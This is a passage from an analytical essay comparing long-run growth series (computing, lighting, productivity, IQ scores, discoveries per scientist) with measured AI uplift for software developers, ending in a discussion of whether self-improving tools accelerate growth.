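An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), put the improvement since 1900 at a factor of one to five trillion, or 30 to 35% a year, in either constant dollars or units of labour. Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War, then a sharp acceleration around the war. If performance rose only tenfold before 1945, it must have grown by roughly 56 to 60% a year afterwards. Hilbert and López found a similar rate, although theirs also rises when the world buys more computers.

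Of the long series, this one comes closest to giving an equivalent in unaided human labour, because it begins with a human calculator. But it covers only computation. A machine that can do as much addition as a trillion clerks can't replace them, because clerks also answer letters and notice when an invoice looks odd.

Nordhaus measured what computers could do instead of counting their components, and found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen much faster than official statistics showed. Estimates can differ greatly between methods. Nordhaus notes that early studies found price falls of 15 to 30% a year and more recent ones 25 to 45%. If prices fall by 25% a year, the same money buys 33% more performance each year, and at 45% it buys 82% more.

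### The price of light

Nordhaus's other long series comes much closer to measuring a result. In a 1996 study, *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, he chose lighting because it is a single service that people have wanted throughout history, while the ways of providing it have changed completely. The unit is the lumen-hour, an amount of visible light over time. An old 60-watt bulb gives off about 800 of them in an hour.

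Our World in Data's *The productivity of labor in producing light* (2018) presents William Nordhaus's results as lumen-hours per hour of labour from 1800 to 1992. In 1800, buying 1,000 lumen-hours of candlelight took about 5.4 hours of work. In 1992, buying the same amount of light from a compact fluorescent bulb took less than half a second of work. This is about a 45,000-fold increase, or 5.7% a year.

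Conventional price indexes miss most of the fall in the price of light because they track the price of candles, then gas, then electricity, but largely ignore the drop when people switch from one to the next. In the working paper, Nordhaus (1994) estimated that such indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century, or by 3.6 to 3.9% a year over 192 years.

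He suggested that growth in real wages and output might therefore be significantly understated. That seems right for goods that changed as much as lamps did, but lighting is an extreme case. A haircut takes about as long as it did in 1800, so statisticians have presumably made much smaller errors in pricing it.

The light series also depends heavily on outsourcing. The worker in 1992 bought his light from a composite system of mines, power stations and bulb factories, and part of the improvement comes from the higher wage he earned by doing other work. The series is a fair measure of his capability to light a room, but a poor measure of how much better he can do things in the lit room, since people don't, for example, read 45,000 times as much as they did in 1800.

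### Output per person and per hour

Economic output is a broader measure of results. The Maddison Project, which reconstructs historical national accounts, estimates that world output per person in 2018 was about 14 times its 1820 level, which is growth of 1.3% a year. Output per hour is a better measure of what people can do with their tools, because output per person also rises when more people take jobs. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses has grown by an average of about 2.1% a year since 1947.

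Total factor productivity tries to separate doing better from using more. In the standard calculation, its growth is

growth in output − *a* × (growth in capital) − (1 − *a*) × (growth in hours worked)

where *a* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, and *a* is one third. The larger inputs account for 2 percentage points, so total factor productivity has grown by 1%. In US private nonfarm businesses it has grown by a little under 1% a year since 1987.

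Output per hour roughly corresponds to capability, and total factor productivity to the narrower definition of intelligence. Output per hour rises when a firm buys its workers more computers, but total factor productivity rises only if the firm gets more from the resources it already has. Because total factor productivity is a residual, it also picks up errors in the other figures, changes in the law and, in farming, the weather.

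Productivity has often grown much more slowly than computing power. Reed College's *Case of the Day* describes how US productivity growth slowed after about 1973 and stayed slow for some two decades. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the number of transistors on a logic chip rose from 2,300 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, or 34% a year, while US productivity growth was two orders of magnitude slower. (The 34% is continuously compounded, which equals about 40% from one year to the next.) Two orders of magnitude is roughly right for total factor productivity, but growth in output per hour was closer to 20 times slower.

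Productivity growth can slow even in industries at the centre of the technology. *Progress of computing* (2023), a later paper than the one with a similar title, cites an estimate that growth in output per hour in Britain's information and communication sector more than halved between 1998–2007 and 2008–2019. The sector was still the fastest-growing in the economy.

Measurement errors can explain the slowdown in growth after 1973 only if they got worse. Official statistics may miss the benefits of computers, but they also missed the benefits of better lamps. If statisticians understated growth by one percentage point both before and after 1973, the true rate would be higher in both periods and the slowdown would be just as large.

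### Tests without tools

IQ tests give a rough record of unaided ability over time. Average scores rose by about three points a decade over much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013. Gains were larger on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material than on tests of knowledge.

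These gains can be compared with the spread of scores, though they can't be stated as a percentage. At three points a decade, scores rise 15 points in fifty years, or one standard deviation, so an average person at the end would have outscored about 84% of people at the start.

Flynn doubted that people had become so much more intelligent in every sense. In his example, a modern test-taker asked what dogs and rabbits have in common says that both are mammals, but someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. That sensible answer scores badly because the test rewards abstract categories. If Flynn was right, part of the gain in scores comes from improvements in what Engelbart called language and methodology, which are cultural tools that even an "unaided" test-taker uses.

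Participants in the discussion under *SRG 4* suggested nutrition, smaller families and less exposure to lead as causes of the gains. One estimated very roughly that falling lead levels raised American teenagers' scores by about five points between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, and by almost nothing afterwards because levels were already low. If several of the causes were one-off improvements like this, the gains should eventually stop.

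In some countries, gains in intelligence test scores have reversed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that scores among Norwegian military conscripts born between 1962 and 1991 rose until the mid-1970s birth cohorts and then fell. They found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers. This counts against explanations based on differences between families, such as less intelligent parents having more children, and suggests that something in the environment changed. Dworak and colleagues (2023) studied nearly 400,000 Americans who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal and matrix reasoning but rose for mentally rotating objects. People chose whether to take this test, so the mix of people taking it may have changed. The Norwegian evidence is much stronger because most young men had to take part.

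Unaided test performance is therefore a poor explanation for recent growth in what people can do. Output per hour in Norway and the United States kept rising while some of these scores fell.

### From computing power to intelligence

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the growth of computing to make a forecast about intelligence. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, sets out the argument in equations. *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers:

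*V* = *c*₁ × *W*, and *dW*/*dt* = *c*₂ × *V*

The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ say how strongly each affects the other. More knowledge leads to better computers, which lead to more knowledge, so *W* grows exponentially:

*W* = *W*₀ × *e*^(*c*₁ × *c*₂ × *t*)

Kurzweil then supposes that the resources people devote to computing grow exponentially too. This makes the growth rate increase exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. As evidence, he says computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of the century and every year by 2005.

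He equates a human brain with 10^16 calculations per second. If his trend held, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and one cent would buy it around 2037. Around 2049, $1,000 would buy the computing power of ten billion brains. He concludes from this that machine intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a factor of billions before 2050.

The first date has passed. A graphics card costing about $1,000 in 2023 could do roughly 10^14 to 10^15 simple operations a second, depending on the precision required, so the trend's prediction was too high by a factor of ten or more. That is a decent forecast over 18 years. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is also uncertain, since he gives 10^19 operations a second for a more detailed simulation, but on his trend a thousandfold underestimate would delay the dates by only about eight years.

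The step from calculations to intelligence is much weaker. The only achievement with a computer that the equations represent is designing the next one. Mother Jones' *Technological brain grows* (2011) quotes a comparison by Hilbert and López, who found the capacity of the world's general-purpose computers in 2007, 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, roughly comparable to the maximum number of nerve impulses in one human brain, about 10^17. Taken literally, those figures make all the computers on earth equal to 64 people, or 640 on Kurzweil's estimate. Yet the computers couldn't have held a conversation as well as a six-year-old, even though they helped run the world's banks and telephone networks, which 640 people couldn't have done.

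To forecast intelligence, or even capability, Kurzweil would need to know how results depend on computing. Suppose results are proportional to *V*^*b*, where *V* is the amount of computing and grows by 58% a year.

| Value of *b* | Annual growth in results |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 2.3% |

All three values are compatible with the same hardware. If each doubling of computing instead adds a fixed amount to the result, as in the invented weather forecasts, percentage growth in the result declines towards zero.

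Double exponential growth would be a partial answer, because the logarithm of a double exponential still grows exponentially. But the evidence for it is mixed. Nordhaus found a break around the Second World War, which doesn't look like a smooth acceleration, and Hilbert and López's rate for general-purpose computers implies a doubling time of 18 months, not a year. Kurzweil also claims that technology's growing power makes the economy grow exponentially. US output per person has grown exponentially since the late nineteenth century, but at a fairly steady rate of about 2% a year, with no sign of the acceleration he sees in computing.

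Kurzweil was more careful about networks than about computing power. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had suggested that the value of a network with *n* users is proportional to *n*². Kurzweil thought this was too high, because doubling the size of the internet increases its value to each user but doesn't double it. He preferred *n* × log *n*. Going from one billion users to two billion multiplies the network's value by about 2.07 under his formula and by four under Metcalfe's. If he had been as cautious about computing power, his main conclusion would have been much less dramatic.

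### Advances per scientist

Counting discoveries would measure intellectual results more directly. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz said he had used four lists of significant advances in science and technology to estimate output per scientist. He found that it fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, or 3.4 to 4.5% a year. He wrote that the total number of recognised advances didn't depend on how many scientists were working.

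Goetz made this claim informally in an online discussion. He offered to email people a draft but hadn't published the data, and he seems to have guessed the growth in the number of scientists from the growth in the number of journals. Bloom and colleagues have since documented falling research productivity more carefully, though in particular fields and over shorter periods.

Goetz blamed limited attention. A field with twice as many researchers reads about twice as many papers, but a few papers get most of those readings, so the number of researchers whose work gets noticed grows much more slowly. He said a model in which people cite whoever others already cite explains almost all the variation in citations, leaving little for the papers' quality to explain.

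Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One participant who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, described how quickly the easy experiments can run out. The first experimenters put some graphene on a surface, attached a few wires and took measurements, which was enough for a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment might require stacking two perfect sheets with a layer of boron nitride between them, placing wires in exact positions and then destroying the surface underneath. Goetz's account seemed to imply that science would progress as fast as it does now even if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, which the same participant doubted.

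Goetz answered that limited attention explains how fame is distributed at any one time as well as across centuries, so there isn't much left to explain by saying that discoveries are running out. But he conceded that better tools might be offsetting the growing difficulty of making discoveries. Another participant pointed out that each explanation fits the known facts and seems obvious to somebody, which is a good reason not to choose between them on this evidence.

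Historians may also list roughly the same number of great advances for each decade. The total would then stay constant however much science improved, and the number per scientist would fall simply because there are more scientists. Goetz partly accepted this point for music, saying that we might have 10,000 composers better than Mozart and be unable to recognise that many. If science is similar, his series measures how many advances historians recognise more than how many scientists make.

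### Testing Grace's suggestion

Grace suggests using GDP to track the intelligence of human groups. GDP suits this purpose because it measures results, covers the whole economy, and includes only value added, so a freelancer's drawings aren't counted twice. But it also rises with population, so it has to be divided by hours worked.

The main objection is that markets price many things besides intellectual achievement. The participant in Grace's reading group who gave the example of professional sport also argued that prices depend on what ordinary buyers want, and that a society might eventually stop organising itself around scarce goods. Statisticians generally value public research at what it costs, so a laboratory that discovers a vaccine initially adds no more to GDP than one that spends the same money and discovers nothing. As a warning, the participant cited Senator William Proxmire's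 Golden Fleece award, which ridiculed public spending he considered wasteful, including scientific research. This is a weaker example because the award reflected a politician's judgement, not a market price.

GDP also rises when a country finds oil, and it leaves out almost all the value of free services such as Wikipedia. A comment in *Superintelligence reading group section 1* complains that futurists who show GDP graphs rarely mention the many difficulties of comparing GDP. The history of lighting suggests that some of these difficulties are large.

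One argument for GDP is that it at least measures results, which the computing series don't. In an example from the *Superintelligence 5* discussion, almost every country has access to the same scientific journals and to technology whose patents have expired, yet output per person differs enormously between countries. One participant explained that knowing about automated farm machinery is very different from being able to get it, maintain it, and find buyers with trucks and fuel. GDP captures much of this difference, which an inventory of accessible information would miss.

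Whether GDP is a reasonable measure therefore depends on what Grace wanted to track. Real output per hour is a good first measure of how capable a whole economy has become at producing what people pay for, though it probably understates the growth. It is a bad measure of how intelligent the economy is, because an oil well or a popular football league can raise output without making anyone better at solving new problems.

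### The rates side by side

| Series | Period | What it measures | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose chips, world capacity | 1986–2007 | A part | 86% |
| General-purpose computers, world capacity | 1986–2007 | A part | 58–61% |
| Transistors per logic chip | 1971–2000 | A part | 40% |
| Computing per constant dollar or unit of labour | 1900–2002 | Cost of an input | 30–35% |
| Telecommunication, bits sent | 1986–2007 | Use of a part | 28% |
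| Storage, world capacity | 1986–2007 | A part | 23–25% |
| Broadcasting, bits delivered | 1986–2007 | Use of a part | 6–7% |
| Light per hour of labour | 1800–1992 | One result | 5.7% |
| US output per hour | since 1947 | Many results | 2.1% |
| World output per person | 1820–2018 | Many results | 1.3% |
| US total factor productivity | since 1987 | Results for given inputs | just under 1% |
| IQ scores | 1909–2013 | Unaided ability | 0.28 points (no percentage) |
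| Significant advances per scientist (informal) | 1800–2000 | Recognised results | −3.4 to −4.5% |

General-purpose computing grew almost 30 times as fast as US output per hour. Some of the gap arises because the figures cover different periods and measure different things. The computing figure rises when people buy more machines, while output per hour is divided by the labour used. Errors in price indexes probably explain some of the gap, but a large gap would remain even if every figure were accurate.

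The main reason is that computing is only a small part of what the economy uses. The growth a cheaper input adds is roughly its share of total costs multiplied by its rate of improvement. If computing makes up 2% of costs and the same money buys 40% more of it each year, it adds about 0.8 percentage points to overall growth, which is a lot for one input but far less than 40%. Similarly, the architect's calculations became 1,000 times faster with little effect on her week, because she spent most of it in meetings.

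The choice of series also exaggerates growth. People tend to collect long records of things that changed dramatically, such as computers and lamps. There is no two-century series for how long committees take to agree on a plan, and such a series might well be flat.

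## How much does AI now add to the output of the people who use it?

Researchers can now measure the growth of software teams more closely than that of any other composite system. Programmers leave a dated record of almost every change they make, and many went from hardly using AI to using it all day in under two years. Published estimates of AI's effect on their work still range from a 19% slowdown to a seventeenfold increase, mostly because researchers count different things.

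### The same work with and without AI

The easiest way to measure uplift is to give everyone the same job and only some of them the tool. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. They asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. The group with Copilot took 56% less time, so it could have written about 2.3 times as many servers in the same time.

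Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that most programming is nothing like this, and that the AI had probably learned from many examples of the same job. In their own trial for METR, they asked programmers to list real jobs from their own projects, then tossed a simulated coin for each one. Depending on the toss, programmers could either use any AI tools they liked, including none, or had to work without generative AI. The effect is

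average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI − 1

so −20% means that AI saves a fifth of the time. The programmers had to describe each job before the toss, because otherwise they might split one job into two when they had AI and appear to get more done.

Assigning jobs by coin toss makes the two sets equally hard only on average. In this trial, the jobs done with AI took 34% longer before any correction, but they also happened to be slightly harder, judging by how long the programmers had expected them to take. Correcting for this reduced the difference to 19%.

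### Slower, but feeling faster

In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. When they could use AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
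| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so AI probably did slow the developers down, but how much is very uncertain. Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also had a lot of knowledge about their projects that the AI lacked, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well.

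The result depends on measuring time. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a job to take, so someone counting lines would have concluded that AI made them much more productive. Some of the extra code may have been useful, since a few developers said AI led them to attempt more than they had planned.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from their study to programmers as a whole, because its sixteen participants were working on code they knew unusually well and the tools are now out of date. The more lasting finding is that the developers misjudged AI's effect on work they had just done by 39 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own uplift.

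### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported data from more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group, and METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of any improvement.

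The main problem was that developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that might take two hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

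A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back jobs that AI helps with. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour jobs, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and does nothing for the rest. AI saves 25% of her time overall. If she holds back 40 of the 50 jobs that AI helps with, the trial includes only 60 jobs and the measured saving is 8%, even if a fair coin flip determines which of those 60 she does with AI.

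The first trial had some of this bias too. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he hadn't wanted to risk having to do important or daunting jobs without AI, and had mostly submitted neat, well-defined ones. So part of the difference between the two trials could come from developers holding back more jobs, or different ones, in the second.

Agents that work by themselves also make time hard to record. Suppose a job takes a developer an hour by hand. An agent also needs an hour, plus ten minutes of the developer's time to give instructions and check the result, and she does something else while it runs. The job takes 17% longer by the clock but 83% less of her attention. METR found that developers working this way had trouble saying how long a job had taken.

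METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. That seems right, because most of these problems leave out tasks or people that AI would have helped a lot, but it is much harder to say how low the estimates are. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates an overall speed-up of about 6%, with a range of 5% to 25% across different kinds of tasks and developers. Its higher figures rely on assumptions that deliberately favour AI.

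Measuring speed on a given job also misses changes in which jobs people choose. In a May survey, METR (2026) therefore asked people separately how much faster AI had made them and how much more value they produced with it. METR considers surveys a useful addition to other evidence, but flawed because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

### A company that set out to double

Companies can follow far more people than a trial can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year. The officer chose to measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes a programmer submits for others to check before it becomes part of the product.

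The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But this increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues therefore measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and subtracted the change in the same month among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. By this method, AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the April 2026 level of use.

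Even that estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Different statistical methods put the average gain since adoption between 14% and 42%, and the lowest estimates could be due to chance. The stricter comparisons may also remove part of AI's real effect, because improvements that reached the whole company at once can't be separated from other changes over the same period. It seems safe to say that AI helped and that 2.09 overstates how much.

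There is little sign that developers split their work into smaller pieces, although the public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers worked only about one extra day a month. The gain also started when each person began using AI, not when the target was announced. It was about 12% at first and reached 100% only after about nine months of use, so a trial of a few weeks would have missed most of it.

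Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022. The gain in older projects was only 12%, which could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial reasonably well, because the developers in it worked on old and very large projects.

Whether the company became twice as productive depends heavily on which system is measured, one developer with an AI or the whole company. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. Some of the gain for a developer with an AI came from giving other people more work, and the company's product now contains much more code that nobody, except perhaps the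 author, has read closely.

This hadn't caused visible damage by April. Developers weren't undoing a larger share of changes than before, but that share wouldn't reflect faults that take a year to appear.

The tools also cost more. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. The company therefore spent about twelve times as much on this tool for each pull request. But developers cost much more than the tool. If each one costs $10,000 a month, a hypothetical but modest figure, the total cost per pull request still fell by about 36%, leaving out the cost of other tools and of the extra reviewing.

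### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several stages of production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI in private. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

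| What they counted | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

An AI company could truthfully advertise a seventeenfold gain from these data, and a sceptic could truthfully call it 30%.

The gains shrink because every stage needs something besides the output of the stage before it. Somebody has to decide what to build, check that the pieces fit together and judge whether the result is ready to release. Demirer and colleagues describe each stage with a formula from production theory. If the stage below produces *A* times as much as before and people put in the same effort as before, output at the next stage is multiplied by

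[*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

Here *θ* (theta) measures how strongly the stage depends on what it receives from below, and *σ* (sigma) measures how easily more of that material can make up for a lack of human effort. They estimate *σ* at 0.25, which is low and makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is 0.5, twice as much code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Ten times as much raises it by 26%, which is about the most any amount could add. If *σ* were 1, ten times as much code would more than triple output.

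A tool that speeds up a late stage can therefore raise output more than one that speeds up an early stage by the same factor, because its gain passes through fewer bottlenecks. The formula assumes people don't move their effort to the stages that are now short of it. In practice, a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing, so the real limit is probably somewhat higher.

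Some of the shrinkage may also come from the units. A release with twice as many new features still counts as one release. Lines of code can overstate output, because AI can write many lines where a person would have written a few, and this exaggerates the drop from lines to commits. The 30% figure is a better guide to finished products than the others, but it doesn't measure their quality.

To see whether people used the extra software, the economists looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. Many of the apps may be bad, or people may take a long time to discover good ones, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The new software could still be valuable, because people have only so many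 hours a day for apps, and a better calendar app might be used less because it saves time.

These results aren't from a randomised trial, and programmers may adopt a new tool just as they start an ambitious project. Matching on earlier activity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The data also leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

### When AI does 80% of the work

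AI companies often report how much of the work AI does. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Fortune (2026) reported a company-wide range of 70% to 90% for Anthropic in January, and about 30% for Microsoft the previous April.

Such shares depend on what is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written by a researcher outside Anthropic, examined an earlier statement by the company's chief executive that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of its teams. It concluded that this was true of a minority of teams, and that the company-wide average for merged code was more like 50%. The newer figure also covers only merged code, and Anthropic says that other automatic tools, not people, produced some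 of the remaining lines.

A larger problem is that we can't measure growth from a share unless we also know the total. In this invented example, a team writes 100 lines a day before it gets AI.

| | Lines by people | Lines by AI | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| AI replaces human writing | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| AI adds to human writing | 100 | 400 | 500 | 80% |

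AI writes 80% of the code in both of the later cases, but output stays the same in one and grows fivefold in the other. If AI replaces code that people would have written, they may still gain time for something else, which a line count wouldn't measure.

Real data can look much more like the second row than the third. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that, in the United States, AI writes 29% of new Python functions (small, reusable pieces of a program). If all of those functions had been additional, output would have risen by about 41%. They estimate that it rose by 3.6%. The two figures don't count quite the same thing, but the gap is large enough to suggest that AI mostly wrote code that people would otherwise have written.

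Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects that this is also too high, citing METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

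Some of the extra work is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. As with the architect's check for glare, the fixes are worth four years of an engineer's time only if Anthropic would have been willing to spend that time on them.

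### Leading a quarter of the research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a second share, for research and development as a whole. As Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, the company rates the work from AL0, where AI has no part in it, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it at AL5. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages.

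Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. It is certainly a sign that the work has been reorganised, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months does not necessarily mean that output grew explosively. A share, like an exam score, cannot exceed 100%, and it can reach 100% without output growing at all.

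The 26% share can give a rough limit on one part of the gain. Suppose it means 26% of the time the work used to take, and that Claude now does that part instantly while everything else takes as long as before. The work would then take 74% of the old time, so progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

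Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model that month, reports no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. This is compatible with the other figures. Eight times as much code may produce much less than twice as much progress, because better models also require computing power for experiments and people who can choose which experiments to run. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck in its engineering, and that its staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

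A company could also progress 60% faster because of AI and still fall short of doubling its speed. METR's outside estimate that Anthropic's models have recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before doesn't contradict the system card either, because it includes the effects of extra computing power, new staff and everything else that changed.

### What a yearly study would have to hold fixed

None of these studies can yet show how fast uplift is growing. METR's two trials come closest to a repeated measurement, but the developers, the pay and the choice of jobs all changed between them. A study repeated every year would have to hold at least the following constant.

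| Hold fixed | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| How jobs enter the study | Developers hold back the jobs that AI helps with most. Researchers could draw jobs at random from a team's existing list. |
| Pay | Lower pay puts off the people who most dislike working without AI. |
| The meaning of "without AI" | The comparison drifts as ordinary tools acquire AI features. METR's first trial allowed search engines, some of which already used AI. |
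| Experience with the tools | A year with many beginners looks like a year with worse tools. |
| The age and size of the projects | A shift towards new projects looks like better AI. |
| The standard of the finished work | Developers can save time by leaving more for reviewers to find. |

The study should count reviewers' time as well as the developer's, and randomly assign whole teams to work with or without AI. If developers were assigned individually, those with AI could give their colleagues so much code to review that the colleagues without AI would get less of their own work done. The comparison would then make AI look better than it is.

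Recruiting participants will get harder as fewer people agree to work without AI, and those who do agree may be out of practice. One solution is to compare this year's tools with last year's. If developers finish 1.2 times as much with the new tools one year and 1.3 times as much the next, the combined gain is a factor of 1.56, and nobody has to give up AI. Companies would have to keep their old models available, which they often don't. Researchers would still need an occasional group without AI to measure the total uplift. METR suggests shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, which might make working without AI tolerable.

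The study would also have to be much larger. METR's estimate for its 47 new developers has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is too imprecise to detect most changes from one year to the next. Reducing the margin to three points would take roughly 16 times as many developers, or about 750, slightly fewer than the 802 in the records of the company that He and colleagues studied.

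## Does growing capability speed up its own growth?

Programmers who use AI to build better AI are carrying out a plan Engelbart made for computers in general in 1962. He wanted his researchers to be the first users of whatever they built, so that each improvement would help them make the next. He suggested starting with tools for computer programmers, because his own project depended on programming and would speed up if the programmers did. He later called this strategy bootstrapping, and his laboratory eventually wrote its software and reports in the system it was developing.

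Engelbart also applied the idea to organisations. In his scheme, an architecture firm does A work when it designs buildings, B work when it improves how it designs them, for example by adopting new software, and C work when it gets better at making such improvements. He thought organisations neglected C work, although its benefits should compound. If he was right about compounding, a growth rate measured today will underestimate later growth, but it will overestimate it if each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

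### A company that improves its own tools

In November 2008 Robin Hanson asked readers of his blog to imagine a company called UberTool. Its team would build tools that were unusually good at improving one another, and would keep using them to do so until the company could more or less take over the world. Hanson asked what would convince anyone that the plan was reasonable.

Hanson then named Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying it. In a single 1968 demonstration, Engelbart's team showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never claimed that his team would take over the world, but Hanson thought the conditions for a runaway set of tools had looked close to perfect. The team still never got far ahead of everyone else, which is a reason to be careful with similar predictions about AI.

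Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's plan wasn't recursive enough. A mouse helps office workers get more done, but it hardly makes anyone better at inventing the mouse's successor. He compared the plan to an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Running the compiler on its own code may make it 50% faster, but a second run adds nothing, because the faster compiler still applies the same optimisations.

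Yudkowsky also suspected that Engelbart had overestimated how much of the work of writing consists of struggling with the typewriter. A word processor doesn't help with the hidden mental work of finding good arguments, so if Engelbart was wrong by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would be only 2%. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a 50% gain in productivity leads to a further gain of 10%, then one of 1%. Together these make the team 1.67 times as productive, which is not enough to overtake a world with a thousand times as many people. A team that creates only 1% of the technology it uses will speed up its overall progress by just 0.5% if it becomes 50% better at its own part.

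Yudkowsky made these numbers up, and nobody seems to have measured how much faster Engelbart's laboratory improved its tools because it used them. I find his point about outside technology more convincing than his point about the mouse, because it doesn't depend on a theory of how people think. An architect who writes her own drawing software still relies on other people's chips, operating systems and networks.

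Several readers answered that UberTool had succeeded after all, as the whole computing industry rather than as one company. One pointed out that nobody could place two billion transistors on a chip without using existing chips. On this view, an explosion is already under way. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity was growing explosively compared with other species, but wanted to reserve the word "explosion" for things that grow very fast relative to the observer. A reader objected that anyone living through such growth would always see the explosion about a dozen doublings ahead.

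### How long the next doubling takes

Whether growth is speeding up doesn't depend on who is watching. A simple model makes the question precise:

*dA*/*dt* = *c* × *A*^*φ*

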